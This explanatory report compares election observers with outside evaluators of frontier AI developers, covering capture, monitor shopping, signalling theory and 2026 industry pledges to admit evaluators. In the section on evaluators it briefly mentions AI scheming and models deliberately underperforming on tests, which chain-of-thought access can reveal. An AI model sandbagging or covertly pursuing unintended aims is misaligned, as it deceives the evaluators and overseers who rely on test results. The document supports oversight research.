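# Credibility, Capture and Leniency in the Outside Assessment of AI Developers, with Lessons from Election Observers

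## What outside assessors do for elections and for AI models

In outside assessment, a separate organisation examines someone's conduct or product and reports its findings to people who cannot examine it themselves. Accountants do this for company finances, rating agencies for bonds, and observers for elections. Since about 2023, a small group of organisations has done it for the most capable AI models.

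Every outside assessment has an assessed party, an assessor and an audience. In an election, the assessed party is the government that runs the vote, the assessor is a group of observers, and the audience includes voters, losing candidates and foreign governments. In AI, the assessed party is a frontier developer, meaning a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that builds the most capable general-purpose models. The assessor is an outside evaluator, and the audience includes customers, lawmakers, insurers and the general public.

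The audience has no good way to check for itself. A voter sees one polling station and some television coverage. The obstacles are greater with AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to understand. Developers agree, at least about the confidentiality. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information from the public: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. The audience therefore has to rely on the assessor. This helps only if the audience has better reasons to trust the assessor than to trust the assessed party, and those reasons can be weak when the assessed party picked the assessor.

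### An observation mission from invitation to final report

A foreign observer group needs an official invitation, usually from the country's election commission or foreign ministry. According to the ACE Project's *Election Observation*, an online handbook on elections, the invitation must come early enough for observers to see the stages before polling day, and the government must accept several conditions. Observers must have access to every phase of the process and to the voting technology, and officials may not make them sign nondisclosure agreements about that technology. Observers must also be free to travel anywhere in the country, to talk to anyone, including disqualified candidates, and to publish their full report, however critical. The government may not limit the size of the mission, influence who serves on it or punish people who speak to it. These conditions come from the 2005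 Declaration of Principles, the common standard of the established groups, and a group can be justified in withdrawing if any one of them is not met.

*The Observers Observed* (Carothers 1997) describes what happens next, and its outline is still accurate. A few long-term observers arrive several months before the vote. They follow candidate registration and the campaign, while short survey missions visit, publish their criticisms and urge the authorities to fix the problems. In the last week, hundreds or thousands of short-term observers arrive across all the groups, and they spread over the country the day before the vote. On election day they travel between polling stations in small teams, spending around half an hour at each to question poll workers and watch people vote. Most stay to see the count begin.

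The morning after the vote, before the results are in, the larger delegations hold press conferences to issue preliminary statements, each hoping to be first. Most observers go home within a day or two. A few long-term observers stay to follow the official results and the losers' complaints. The final report comes weeks or months later, when, as Carothers remarked, the election is old news.

This timetable is a problem because the verdict that most people hear rests on the least evidence. Carothers argued that focusing on election day makes verdicts more favourable. Governments had learned to manipulate elections earlier, by obstructing candidates, slanting state television or spending public money on the ruling party's campaign, and then to hold an orderly vote. Observers who came only for the week of the vote missed the earlier manipulation. Even groups that had watched for months tended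 to focus their first statements on polling day.

The Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), the European Union, the Organization of American States and the African Union, all intergovernmental bodies, send some of the best-known missions. Non-governmental groups such as the Carter Center and the National Democratic Institute, both American, send others. The quality of missions varies widely. More than 80 foreign groups came to observe Nicaragua's 1996 elections, and Carothers considered a small core of them serious and many of the rest amateurs.

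Domestic citizen groups do not need an invitation to observe, because their claim rests on citizens' right to take part in public affairs, but they still need accreditation. The ACE Project puts the number of citizen observers at over four million, in more than 100 countries. Because local observers are numerous and cheap to deploy, a group can keep one person in the same polling station from opening through the count. This makes it possible to run a parallel vote tabulation, in which the group draws a random sample of polling stations, has its observers report the count at each, estimates the national result and compares it with the official one. The weak point of citizen observers is their safety, since they live under the government they are watching.

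### What AI evaluators do

Evaluators test models, review the arguments that developers make about risk, and check whether developers follow their own safety policies. The field is small, and a few names recur:

- METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do on their own and studies whether developers might lose control of them. It lives on donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access from them.
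- Apollo Research looks for scheming, which means an AI system covertly pursuing aims its makers did not intend. It became a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) in 2026 and, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, also offers its own tool for monitoring AI agents.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds open tools for studying how models behave and investigates problems such as rogue agents and manipulation, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
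- SecureBio works on biological risks and is the source of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that developers use to gauge a model's knowledge of virology.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before their release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work for the American government. Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes' tests with finding safety problems that developers then addressed before release.

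Testing is the most familiar of the three jobs. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, then an unreleased Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions. The tasks were too few and too easy to show the limits of its abilities. METR still concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, relying on the trend from earlier models and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. Even the conclusions of a capability test can therefore depend on what the developer chooses to share.

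Some tests need more than access to the finished product. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving evaluators versions of a model with fewer safeguards, which shows what the model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards. Several groups also received the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test.

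Reviewing a risk report is closer to refereeing a scientific paper. The developer writes a document arguing that the risk from its models is acceptably low, and the evaluator judges whether the argument holds. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, it agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research, but not that Anthropic had shown this. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion on other evidence, including its tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A reader who saw only that conclusion would have missed most of the criticism.

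A compliance audit checks whether a developer follows its safety policy. If the policy names a capability level that triggers extra precautions, for instance, the auditor checks whether the company has reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, came close to such an audit. METR again judged the catastrophic risk low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

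A full audit, the least developed of the three jobs, would need internal records and staff interviews as well as a model to test. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. In January 2026 they judged this to be the best that existing practice offered. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They do not think the top two levels are feasible yet. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access close to an employee's. This may narrow the gap between current practice and the higher levels. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists checking that the company keeps its safety commitments among the things these evaluators could do.

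Until recently, AI evaluators often worked on the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research objected in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before the public sees it, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was then preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is still a good one. Carothers made much the same argument about election observers who arrive for the final week.

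### Lenient verdicts, monitor shopping, catering and capture

A verdict is lenient if it is more favourable than the evidence available to the assessor supports. Carothers describes a likely example from Russia's 1996 presidential election. Dozens of groups, with well over a thousand observers in total, mostly endorsed the process warmly. They said comparatively little about Boris Yeltsin's campaign, which had almost certainly used state resources, paid journalists for friendly stories and benefited from biased state television. Anyone following Russian television could have noticed the bias, so groups with people in the country for months had the evidence. Observers who flew in for the weekend may have missed it, which would be a mistake rather than leniency.

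In monitor shopping, the assessed party chooses assessors, or adds friendly ones, to get a favourable verdict. For example, a government that expects criticism from the OSCE might also invite a delegation of sympathetic foreign legislators, whose praise then leads the evening news without anyone having lowered a standard. Brundage and colleagues worry about the same behaviour in AI and want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

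Catering is leniency that the assessor offers on its own initiative. For example, an evaluator that hopes to test a developer's next model might cut the word "inadequate" from its summary without being asked.

Capture is a lasting state in which an assessor serves the interests of those it assesses, whether because of money, access, career ties or a shared outlook. For example, an evaluator might recruit from one developer, lose staff to it and depend on it for access. After some years, its staff may find the developer's view of risk sensible without thinking about any particular contract. Capture through a shared outlook is the hardest kind to prove. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Such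 ties do not by themselves amount to capture by developers, because a critic would also have to show that the developers share the outlook and that it makes the verdicts more lenient.

A single favorable report fits any of these explanations, and it also fits an honest assessor looking at a well-run election or a safe model. Patterns across many reports are better evidence. If clients shop for lenient assessors, strict ones stay strict but lose work. An assessor that caters to its clients would judge the ones it most wants to keep more leniently than the others. A captured assessor would be lenient even when it had no contract to win.

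### How the two fields compare

| | Elections | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The government invites foreign groups; citizen groups choose themselves but need accreditation | Mostly the developer |
| Who pays | Mostly foreign governments, intergovernmental bodies and donors | Developers, donors or taxpayers, depending on the evaluator |
| Who controls access | The government, though much of an election happens in public | The developer |
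| What independent evidence exists | Citizen observers, parallel vote tabulations, party agents, the press | Tests of released models; very little about unreleased models or company practice |
| Who acts on the verdict | Foreign governments, donors, opposition parties and courts, if they choose to | Mainly the developer; sometimes its board, customers or a regulator |

One large difference is who pays. Outside funders pay for most election observation, and the Declaration of Principles rules out support from the host government. AI assessment has no equivalent rule. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either direct payment or credit for using its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline the compensation.

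The other large difference is what people can see without permission. Even if a government refuses every foreign observer, millions of people still see the election. Candidates know when officials have struck them off the ballot, journalists can record the television coverage, and where polling stations post their counts, anyone can add them up. An evaluator of an AI developer has access only to the models, documents and staff that the company chooses, usually under a private contract. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what becomes public.

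Once a company releases a model, anyone can test it and repeat the test as often as they like, which nobody can do with an election. But outsiders can't check what happens inside the company this way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using extensive internal data. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely and could say that there were redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That may be a sound reason, but readers still have to take METR's word for much of the case, with no accounts from citizen observers or rival parties to compare it against.

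## Why governments and AI developers invite assessors they could refuse

A government can turn foreign observers away at the border, and an AI developer can usually keep evaluators out of its offices. By 2006, foreign observers attended more than 80% of the world's national elections, and the leaders who had invited them included Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, Slobodan Milošević of Yugoslavia and Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus. A government that plans a clean election loses little by letting observers in, but it is less clear why one that plans to cheat would invite them. *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, by the political scientist Susan Hyde (2011), offers an explanation. Her theory is a useful starting point for AI, but it only partly explains the events of 2026.

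### Hyde's signalling theory

Hyde starts from a problem that the economist George Akerlof described in the market for used cars. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a price that reflects the average. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so eventually only bad cars are for sale. A country that has recently begun to hold elections is like the owner of a good car. Foreign governments want to reward democracies with aid, trade and membership in international organisations, but they can't tell a leader who would accept defeat from one who wouldn't. Holding an election is little evidence that a leader would accept defeat, since North Korea holds elections too.

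Hyde calls leaders who follow the rules and leave office if they lose "true democrats". A "pseudo-democrat" cheats when victory is in doubt, and does not willingly hand over power after a defeat. With honest governments and cheats as shorthand for the two, the argument goes like this:

1. At first nobody invites observers, so a government without them gives nothing away.
2. The rewards for looking democratic grow, and some honest governments invite observers to prove themselves. They risk little beyond annoying voters who dislike foreign meddling. A cheat risks exposure, has to spend more on hiding the fraud, and loses stolen votes wherever an observer's presence deters the theft. Because an invitation costs a cheat more, it is evidence of honesty.
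3. Foreign governments come to expect invitations from every honest government, and they infer that one without observers has something to hide.
4. Refusing now gives a cheat away for certain. Inviting is the better gamble as long as there is some chance of fooling the observers, so cheats start inviting them too.

By 2009 the third step was so well established that politicians and newspapers around the world treated Iran's refusal to admit observers as evidence of a stolen election. Some governments still didn't invite observers. Until recently, established democracies had no need to prove that their elections were fair, and one-party states had no hope of a favorable report. Egypt could safely refuse because the United States supported it for strategic reasons.

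Election observation could spread without anyone planning it. Honest governments invited observers because they wanted to stand out, and they gained nothing when cheating governments did the same. Hyde contrasts this account with the usual explanation of international norms, by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, in which committed activists persuade some states to adopt a practice and then press the rest to follow. Judith Kelley, another political scientist, has applied that explanation to election observation. Hyde replies that the governments holding the elections asked first, and that the organisations that might have promoted observation were reluctant to do it. The United Nations turned down requests from sovereign states until 1990, because it said observing would interfere in their domestic affairs. Hyde finds almost no advocates for the practice until after the Cold War, when it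 had already spread widely.

### The spread of observed elections, 1960 to 2006

The earliest requests came in 1958, when José Figueres, the democratic president of Costa Rica, and Fulgencio Batista, the dictator of Cuba, each asked the United Nations and the Organization of American States to send election observers. Both organisations refused. In 1962 the Organization of American States sent three people to observe an election in Costa Rica, which most histories count as the first internationally observed election in a sovereign state.

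Hyde's data cover 1,759 national elections in 157 countries. Until the early 1970s observers attended fewer than five a year, and from 1973 to 1976 they attended none. Election observation then grew in Latin America and spread rapidly through Africa and Europe from about 1990.

The order in which governments began inviting observers fits the theory. Between 1970 and 1990, those that invited observers were more democratic than the world average. After 1990 the difference disappeared, as less democratic governments began inviting them too. Elections that people expected to be fraudulent made up roughly 40% of elections in the developing world throughout the period, and by 2006 nearly all of them had observers.

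The rewards also help explain who invited observers and when. During the Cold War, Western governments cared more about a country's stance on communism than about its elections, so only their allies could expect much credit for looking democratic. Almost all the governments that invited observers before 1989 were American allies. The exceptions were Nicaragua, which changed sides during the period, and three former British colonies. Governments whose intentions were hard to read had the most to gain from inviting observers. Transitional governments had observers at 23% of their elections before 1988, 85% after 1988, and all of them after 1995.

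The statistical evidence on rewards is weaker. Hyde analysed 710 elections between 1991 and 2005, using the share of a country's aid that went to democracy and governance as a stand-in for the benefits on offer. A country at the 75th percentile was only about 4 percentage points more likely to have observers than one at the 25th. Uncertainty about the government's intentions made a difference of 43 points. The strongest predictor was a previous invitation, which raised the probability from 27% to 89%. This pattern would appear if refusing had become harmful to governments, but habit would also produce it. The aid measure is also crude, as Hyde acknowledges, because nobody recorded what each leader hoped to gain.

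Ethiopia gives a better sense of the stakes. In 2005 it received nearly a third of its budget from the United States and members of the European Union. Its prime minister, Meles Zenawi, had refused observers in 2000, but this time the government admitted more than 300. Their first statements were favourable. Then the government announced a landslide before officials had compiled the results, and banned protests. Thirty-six protesters died within a week. The EU's observers turned sharply critical, while the Carter Center was more cautious, and the government used the difference to discredit the EU. Meles stayed in power, but by January 2006 donors had halted more than $375 million in direct budget support. They were reacting to the killings as well as to the observers, so nobody can say how much of that money Ethiopia lost because of the observers' verdict.

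### What an invitation proves

An example with invented numbers shows how much an audience should learn from an invitation. Suppose that 100 governments hold elections, and the audience knows that half of them are honest but not which half. All 50 honest governments invite observers, and so do 30 of the 50 dishonest ones.

Before any invitations go out, the audience should assume a 50% chance that a given government is honest. An invitation raises this to 62.5%, because 50 of the 80 governments that invite observers are honest. A refusal lowers it to zero, because only dishonest governments refuse.

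Next, suppose the observers never fail an honest government and catch half of the cheats. They fail 15 governments and pass 65, of which 50 are honest, so a pass raises the audience's belief that a government is honest to 77%. If the observers catch nobody, all 80 governments pass and the belief stays at 62.5%, the same as after the invitation alone.

The general formula is:

belief after a pass = *h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*) × *q* × (1 − *c*))

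Here *h* is the share of governments that are honest, *q* is the share of cheats that invite observers, and *c* is the share of those cheats that the observers catch. As more governments invite observers, *q* rises towards 1. Once every cheat invites them, an invitation leaves the audience's belief that a government is honest at its initial 50%, and only the observers' findings can change it. A pass from observers who catch half the cheats raises it to only 67%.

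On the same numbers, a cheat does best with observers who the audience thinks catch half the cheats but who in fact catch none, because every cheat that invites them gets a 77% reputation. Observers who everyone knows will catch nobody leave it at 62.5%. Observers who really do catch half the cheats give it an even chance of a 77% reputation and an even chance of exposure, which averages out at about 38%.

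Invitations therefore create demand for assessors who look strict but are not. Honest governments have little immediate reason to object, because a pass from one of these assessors gives them as much credibility as a pass from a strict one. The audience is misled, because it thinks 77% of the governments that passed are honest when only 62.5% are. Hyde's basic model leaves this out, because its observers report the fraud they find. In practice, low-quality observers meet some of this demand.

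### From the September pledges to the December deadlines

Election observation took about thirty years to become expected, whereas AI developers went from a first public offer to a set of deadlines in less than three months.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower race towards superintelligence. The essay also promised outside evaluators permanent access, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei urged rivals to accept evaluators as well in a television interview, *Anthropic CEO calls for competitors to agree to "third-party evaluators"* (CBS News, 2026).

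Within a week, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had all responded by publicly backing embedded evaluators. As Ough (2026) pointed out in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, this was unusual because these executives rarely support one another in public, and Musk calls Altman "Scam Altman". Anthropic and OpenAI signed contracts with evaluators that autumn.

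On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, many of them evaluators, responded to the pledges with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They welcomed the pledges and set out conditions that would make them credible. They said frontier developers should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or do other significant business with it, and its pay should not depend on its findings. The evaluator should also have full editorial control, access similar to that of the company's highly privileged staff, and protection from retaliation. Some signatories had an interest because they run organisations that would do this work, but several of the conditions would also restrict how those organisations earn money.

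On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). They promised internal controls on their models, internal teams to monitor safety, outside audits, and oversight by an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Nadella had endorsed embedded evaluators two weeks earlier.

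The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
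| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for technical controls on its models |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring basic internal standards for these controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping the accord |

There is a date for hiring an auditor but, as Stan notes, none for finishing an audit. The board meeting is only an aim.

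The larger gap is that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls under review, and agree with it on a scope that left out the major risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. The drafters could have drawn on the evaluators' letter, which had proposed a definition of independence eleven days before the signing.

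### Signalling, public pressure and expected law

Hyde's theory fits the September pledges fairly well. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was commercialising AI too fast, so the company could gain by proving that it deserved its reputation for caution. It made a burdensome offer, and its rivals endorsed the idea within days, when silence might have looked like an admission. However, going first does not prove good faith, since the dictator Batista asked for observers in the same year as Figueres.

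Amodei's appeal to competitors is harder to explain as signalling. An honest government gains by standing apart from the others, and Hyde points out that copying only increases the competition for limited rewards, yet Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asking competitors to copy his company. One likely reason is that evaluators take up staff time and may find problems that delay a release, so a company could fall behind if it alone admitted them, but not if its competitors did too. Hyde discusses norms of this kind, which last because everyone gains from keeping them, and rejects them as an explanation for election observation because governments that cheat gain nothing from being watched. The explanation is more plausible in AI, especially as Amodei's essay also asked the whole industry to slow down. Signalling is still a possible motive, because careless developers would stand out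 if every developer had to admit strict evaluators.

Hyde's test of the activist explanation gives a different result for AI, where the advocates came first. Brundage and colleagues had published their case for auditing frontier developers in January. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A draft federal bill of the same date, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a subtitle on independent verification. In a July essay, Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces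 the talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about such a body to that essay, and dates them to before the September alarm over AI safety. The companies were already preparing for outside testing when Amodei made the offer.

The companies' expectation of regulation explains the accord better than signalling does. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that they signed at the White House, which was considering whether to make the terms binding. A company that expects regulation has good reason to accept a loose version early, either to influence the final text or to make legislation seem unnecessary. Careful and careless companies have this motive equally, so an outsider can learn very little from a signature about which kind of company signed. In the terms of the worked example, *q* is close to 1, so the value of the accord depends almost entirely on *c*,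 the auditors' ability to catch problems, and the companies choose the auditors.

Election history offers one argument for a weak accord. Hyde argues that half-hearted enforcement can draw in governments that would never have submitted to a strict regime. Once refusing observers had become a bad sign, they could lengthen their missions and look for subtler fraud, and most governments kept inviting them because refusing would have looked worse. An accord that begins with vague audits could tighten in the same way. But the pressure to tighten election observation came largely from observer groups and from foreign governments that wanted accurate reports and could withhold aid. AI developers face no equivalent of Ethiopia's donors. Mark Zuckerberg spoke at the signing about the need for public confidence, and Desai expects business customers to care who did an assessment, but neither puts as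 definite a pressure on developers as suspended aid puts on a government.

The companies' next choices should help show their motives. A developer that wants to prove something has reason to pick an auditor with a record of harsh findings and let it publish, while one that mainly wants to prevent legislation can hire any firm by 31 December and do nothing more. If refusal has become a bad sign in AI, as it did in elections, customers and officials will start asking Microsoft and Amazon why they did not sign.

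## How governments choose among observer groups

Once nearly every government invites observers, the choice of observers matters more than the invitation. In monitor shopping, a government can invite only groups it expects to approve the election, or it can invite both strict and friendly groups and cite the friendly verdict to counter the harsh one.

The Cambodian government kept the main opposition party from competing in the 2018 election, and the United Nations and the European Union refused to observe. Morrison, Savun and colleagues (2023) report in *Competing Verdicts* that the government instead hosted members of parliament from right-wing populist parties in Europe and told the international press that "EU observers" approved of the election. One of these visitors, from the UK Independence Party, said of the opposition, "I know nothing about it".

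*Election Monitoring* (Daxecker and Schneider, 2014) introduces the problem with Kazakhstan's 2004 parliamentary election, for which the government used a mixture of observer groups. The OSCE and the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, both reported serious irregularities. A delegation from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), an organisation of former Soviet republics, found only minor shortcomings that had not affected the result. The Kazakh electoral commission's website carried a long quotation from the head of the CIS delegation and the kinder passages from the two critical reports, but left out the criticism. President Nazarbayev's party kept its official share of more than 60% of the vote, and no mass protests followed.

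The gamble can also fail. In Peru in 2000, all three observer missions condemned the presidential election, so President Fujimori had no favorable verdict to cite. Widespread protests followed, and he resigned and fled to Japan. Daxecker and Schneider suggest that Fujimori, who had strong control over the media, may have hoped to keep the reports from voters.

### Which governments invite a mixture

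A government that expects a favorable verdict has little reason to invite a friendly group, because voters may take the invitation as a sign of weakness. Daxecker and Schneider therefore expected strict and friendly groups to be invited together mainly by governments that feared criticism and could not simply refuse strict observers. They had in mind governments with a recent history of fraud, governments that were neither clearly democratic nor clearly authoritarian, and governments that relied on foreign aid.

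They tested this on 1,638 rounds of national elections from 1980 to 2004, counting each runoff as a separate round. They coded a group as low-quality if it almost never criticised a fraudulent election. Only four groups in their data qualified: the CIS, the African Union, the Southern African Development Community (SADC) and the International Human Rights Law Group. Three had never criticised a problematic election, and the African Union had criticised fewer than 15% of the highly fraudulent ones it attended.

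| Observers present | Election rounds | Share of observed rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One low-quality group only | 36 | 9% |
| Two or more low-quality groups only | 0 | 0% |
| A mixture of low-quality and high-quality groups | 62 | 16% |
| One high-quality group only | 139 | 36% |
| Two or more high-quality groups only | 151 | 39% |

Fraud at the previous election raised the probability of a mixture by about 6 percentage points, a large effect given that only about 4% of all the rounds, observed or not, had a mixture. Because past fraud did not significantly predict any other combination, this result is the study's best evidence that some governments add friendly observers as insurance. Aid is weaker evidence, because governments that received more of it were more likely to invite strict groups alone as well as a mixture. Aid may explain why a government admits the OSCE, but it does not explain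 why that government also admits the CIS.

Inviting only friendly groups was rarer, and no government invited two of them without a strict one. Daxecker and Schneider attribute this to the small number of friendly groups and to how little legitimacy a second doubtful endorsement would add. Availability also mattered, as mixtures of friendly and strict groups made up 30% of observed rounds in Africa but only 3% in the Americas, which had few friendly groups.

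### The growth in low-quality observers

The supply of friendly groups has since grown. In *Zombies Ahead*, Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024) gathered data on 1,067 national elections between 2000 and 2020, leaving out long-established rich democracies. They looked for every international group at each election, whereas earlier datasets had followed a fixed list of well-known groups. They started with the lists in Carter Center and EU reports, then searched news, government and regional websites in several languages, and found 141 groups.

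They define a low-quality observer, often called a zombie monitor, as a group that is neither willing nor able to report fraud. Such a group may send a handful of people for election day alone, visit few polling stations or none, and praise the vote before the polls have closed. Willingness and ability are hard to measure directly, so the team used two stand-ins:

- The main coding counts a group as low-quality if it has not endorsed the Declaration of Principles. This covers 107 of the 141 groups.
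- The alternative coding goes by final reports. A group counts as low-quality if, for most of its missions, it published either nothing or fewer than three pages. This covers 113 groups, including 14 that have endorsed the Declaration. High-quality groups' reports average 43 pages.

Both codings contain mistakes. The Declaration is voluntary and weakly enforced, so a timid group can sign it and remain timid. Some groups that have not signed may be honest. The full list, in the *Supporting Information for "Zombies Ahead"*, includes the CIS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, but also NATO, the Nordic Council and the UN's human rights office, three bodies that few people would call zombies. Many groups on the list observed only one or a few elections, however, so mislabeling one of them has little effect on the totals.

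Under the main coding scheme, low-quality observers attended about 23% of elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020. The number of elections with high-quality observers stayed roughly level, and by the end of the period the two kinds of observer attended about the same number of elections.

Azerbaijan's 2020 parliamentary election suggests what governments gain from the newer observer groups. The OSCE's 42-page report concluded that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. The CIS's ten-page report called the election competitive, open and free. Another low-quality observer, the regional organisation GUAM, declared that the election had met international standards, including those of the OSCE.

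### Ties to Russia and the question of motive

Sunn Bush and colleagues found only limited support for the usual explanation for low-quality observers, which is that authoritarian rulers invite them to validate stolen elections. More democratic countries were less likely to host these groups, but the relationship lost statistical significance once they controlled for recent changes in democracy, first multiparty elections and income. On the alternative coding, it was never significant. Partial democracies were the most likely hosts, which fits Daxecker and Schneider's account of governments under pressure from both sides.

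Ties to Russia were a more consistent predictor. With other factors at their averages, the predicted probability of hosting a low-quality observer was 42% for a country that exported nothing to Russia and 60% for one that sent a quarter of its exports there. The same tests of trade and shared memberships with China, reported in the supporting information, showed no such link.

Russia had reason to increase the supply of observer groups, because observers' criticism had helped set off protests in other post-Soviet countries, and some of those protests brought down governments. In 2002, the CIS adopted a framework for observing elections. That same year, a nominally independent group called CIS-EMO started in the Russian city of Nizhny Novgorod. Its reports were almost identical to those of the CIS. In 2018, people tied to the Russian government helped found another group, AFRIC, which later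 observed elections in several African countries.

Membership in authoritarian regional organisations also predicted low-quality observers, though less reliably. The team scored each country by how democratic its fellow members were, on a scale from 0 to 1. A country whose fellow members averaged 0.2 had a 58% predicted probability of hosting a low-quality group, against 37% for one whose fellow members averaged 0.6. The effect was no longer significant when the team controlled for the number of organisations a country shared with Russia, so Russian-led organisations may account for much of it.

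These organisations often expect members to host their observers. The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa describes hosting as a sign of solidarity between its peoples. SADC trains its observers, but its member governments do not let it publish the observers' final reports. Both Zimbabwe, an autocracy, and South Africa, a democracy that had much less need of a favourable verdict, have hosted SADC observers.

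South Africa shows why attendance alone is weak evidence of monitor shopping, because monitor shopping depends on the government's motive. The dataset records which groups came, but not who approached whom, which groups the government turned away or what it expected them to conclude. A government that trades heavily with Russia might invite the CIS to obtain praise, but it might also want to please Moscow, copy its neighbours or honour a treaty. Sunn Bush and colleagues say they cannot separate Russian pressure from familiarity with Russian-backed groups. Countries that trade heavily with Russia also tend to have a Soviet past, which could encourage the same choice for other reasons. Habit may also play a part. In the supporting analyses, a country that had hosted a low-quality group before was about 40 percentage points more likely to host one again.

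Researchers would need the invitations, with their dates and any refusals, to establish motive. Without these, the history of a single country can help. Morrison and colleagues recount that Azerbaijan hosted a small number of Western groups in 1998 and 2000. It began to invite the CIS and others in 2003, the year observers' criticism helped spur the revolution in neighbouring Georgia. In 2013 more than 20 groups came, and the European Stability Initiative, a think tank, saw this as an attempt to dilute the OSCE's criticism. The timing makes it likely that Azerbaijan was shopping for lenient observers, though the statistics cannot show how common this is elsewhere.

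### How often observers disagree

A mixture of observer groups is useful to a government only if their verdicts differ, and they often do. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Kelley, 2012) drew on a study of 1,324 national elections from 1975 to 2004, about a third of them observed. After Zimbabwe's 2002 presidential election, the Commonwealth Secretariat and the Electoral Institute of South Africa were highly critical, a West African regional organisation praised the vote, and SADC's assessment fell in between. Groups similarly contradicted one another over Nigeria in 2003. In Cambodia in 1998, the assessments varied so much that politicians could pick whichever suited them.

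Kelley's data stop in 2004 and cover a limited set of organisations. Morrison and colleagues used news reports on a wider range of groups. They found that among elections that at least one group criticised, another group contradicted the criticism in 46% of cases after 1990 and 55% after 2000. They describe Kelley's rate as slightly lower. In the sample for their main analysis, only 9% of the elections with more than one group drew both outright approval and outright condemnation, because most elections drew no outright condemnation.

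Having several observers does not always help the government. Kelley (2009) argued in *The More the Merrier?* that groups strengthen one another when they agree, as they did in Peru. Her figures, which Daxecker and Schneider cite, also show harsher verdicts at elections with more than one group. But troubled elections may attract more observers, so the figures do not prove that adding a group makes the others stricter.

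Kelley reports in a footnote that she found many observer groups that had been too lenient and none that had invented fraud. When groups disagree, therefore, the harshest assessment is usually the most credible. At least one later case may be an exception. The Organization of American States alleged serious irregularities in Bolivia's 2019 election, and the president left office, but analysts later questioned the organization's statistics.

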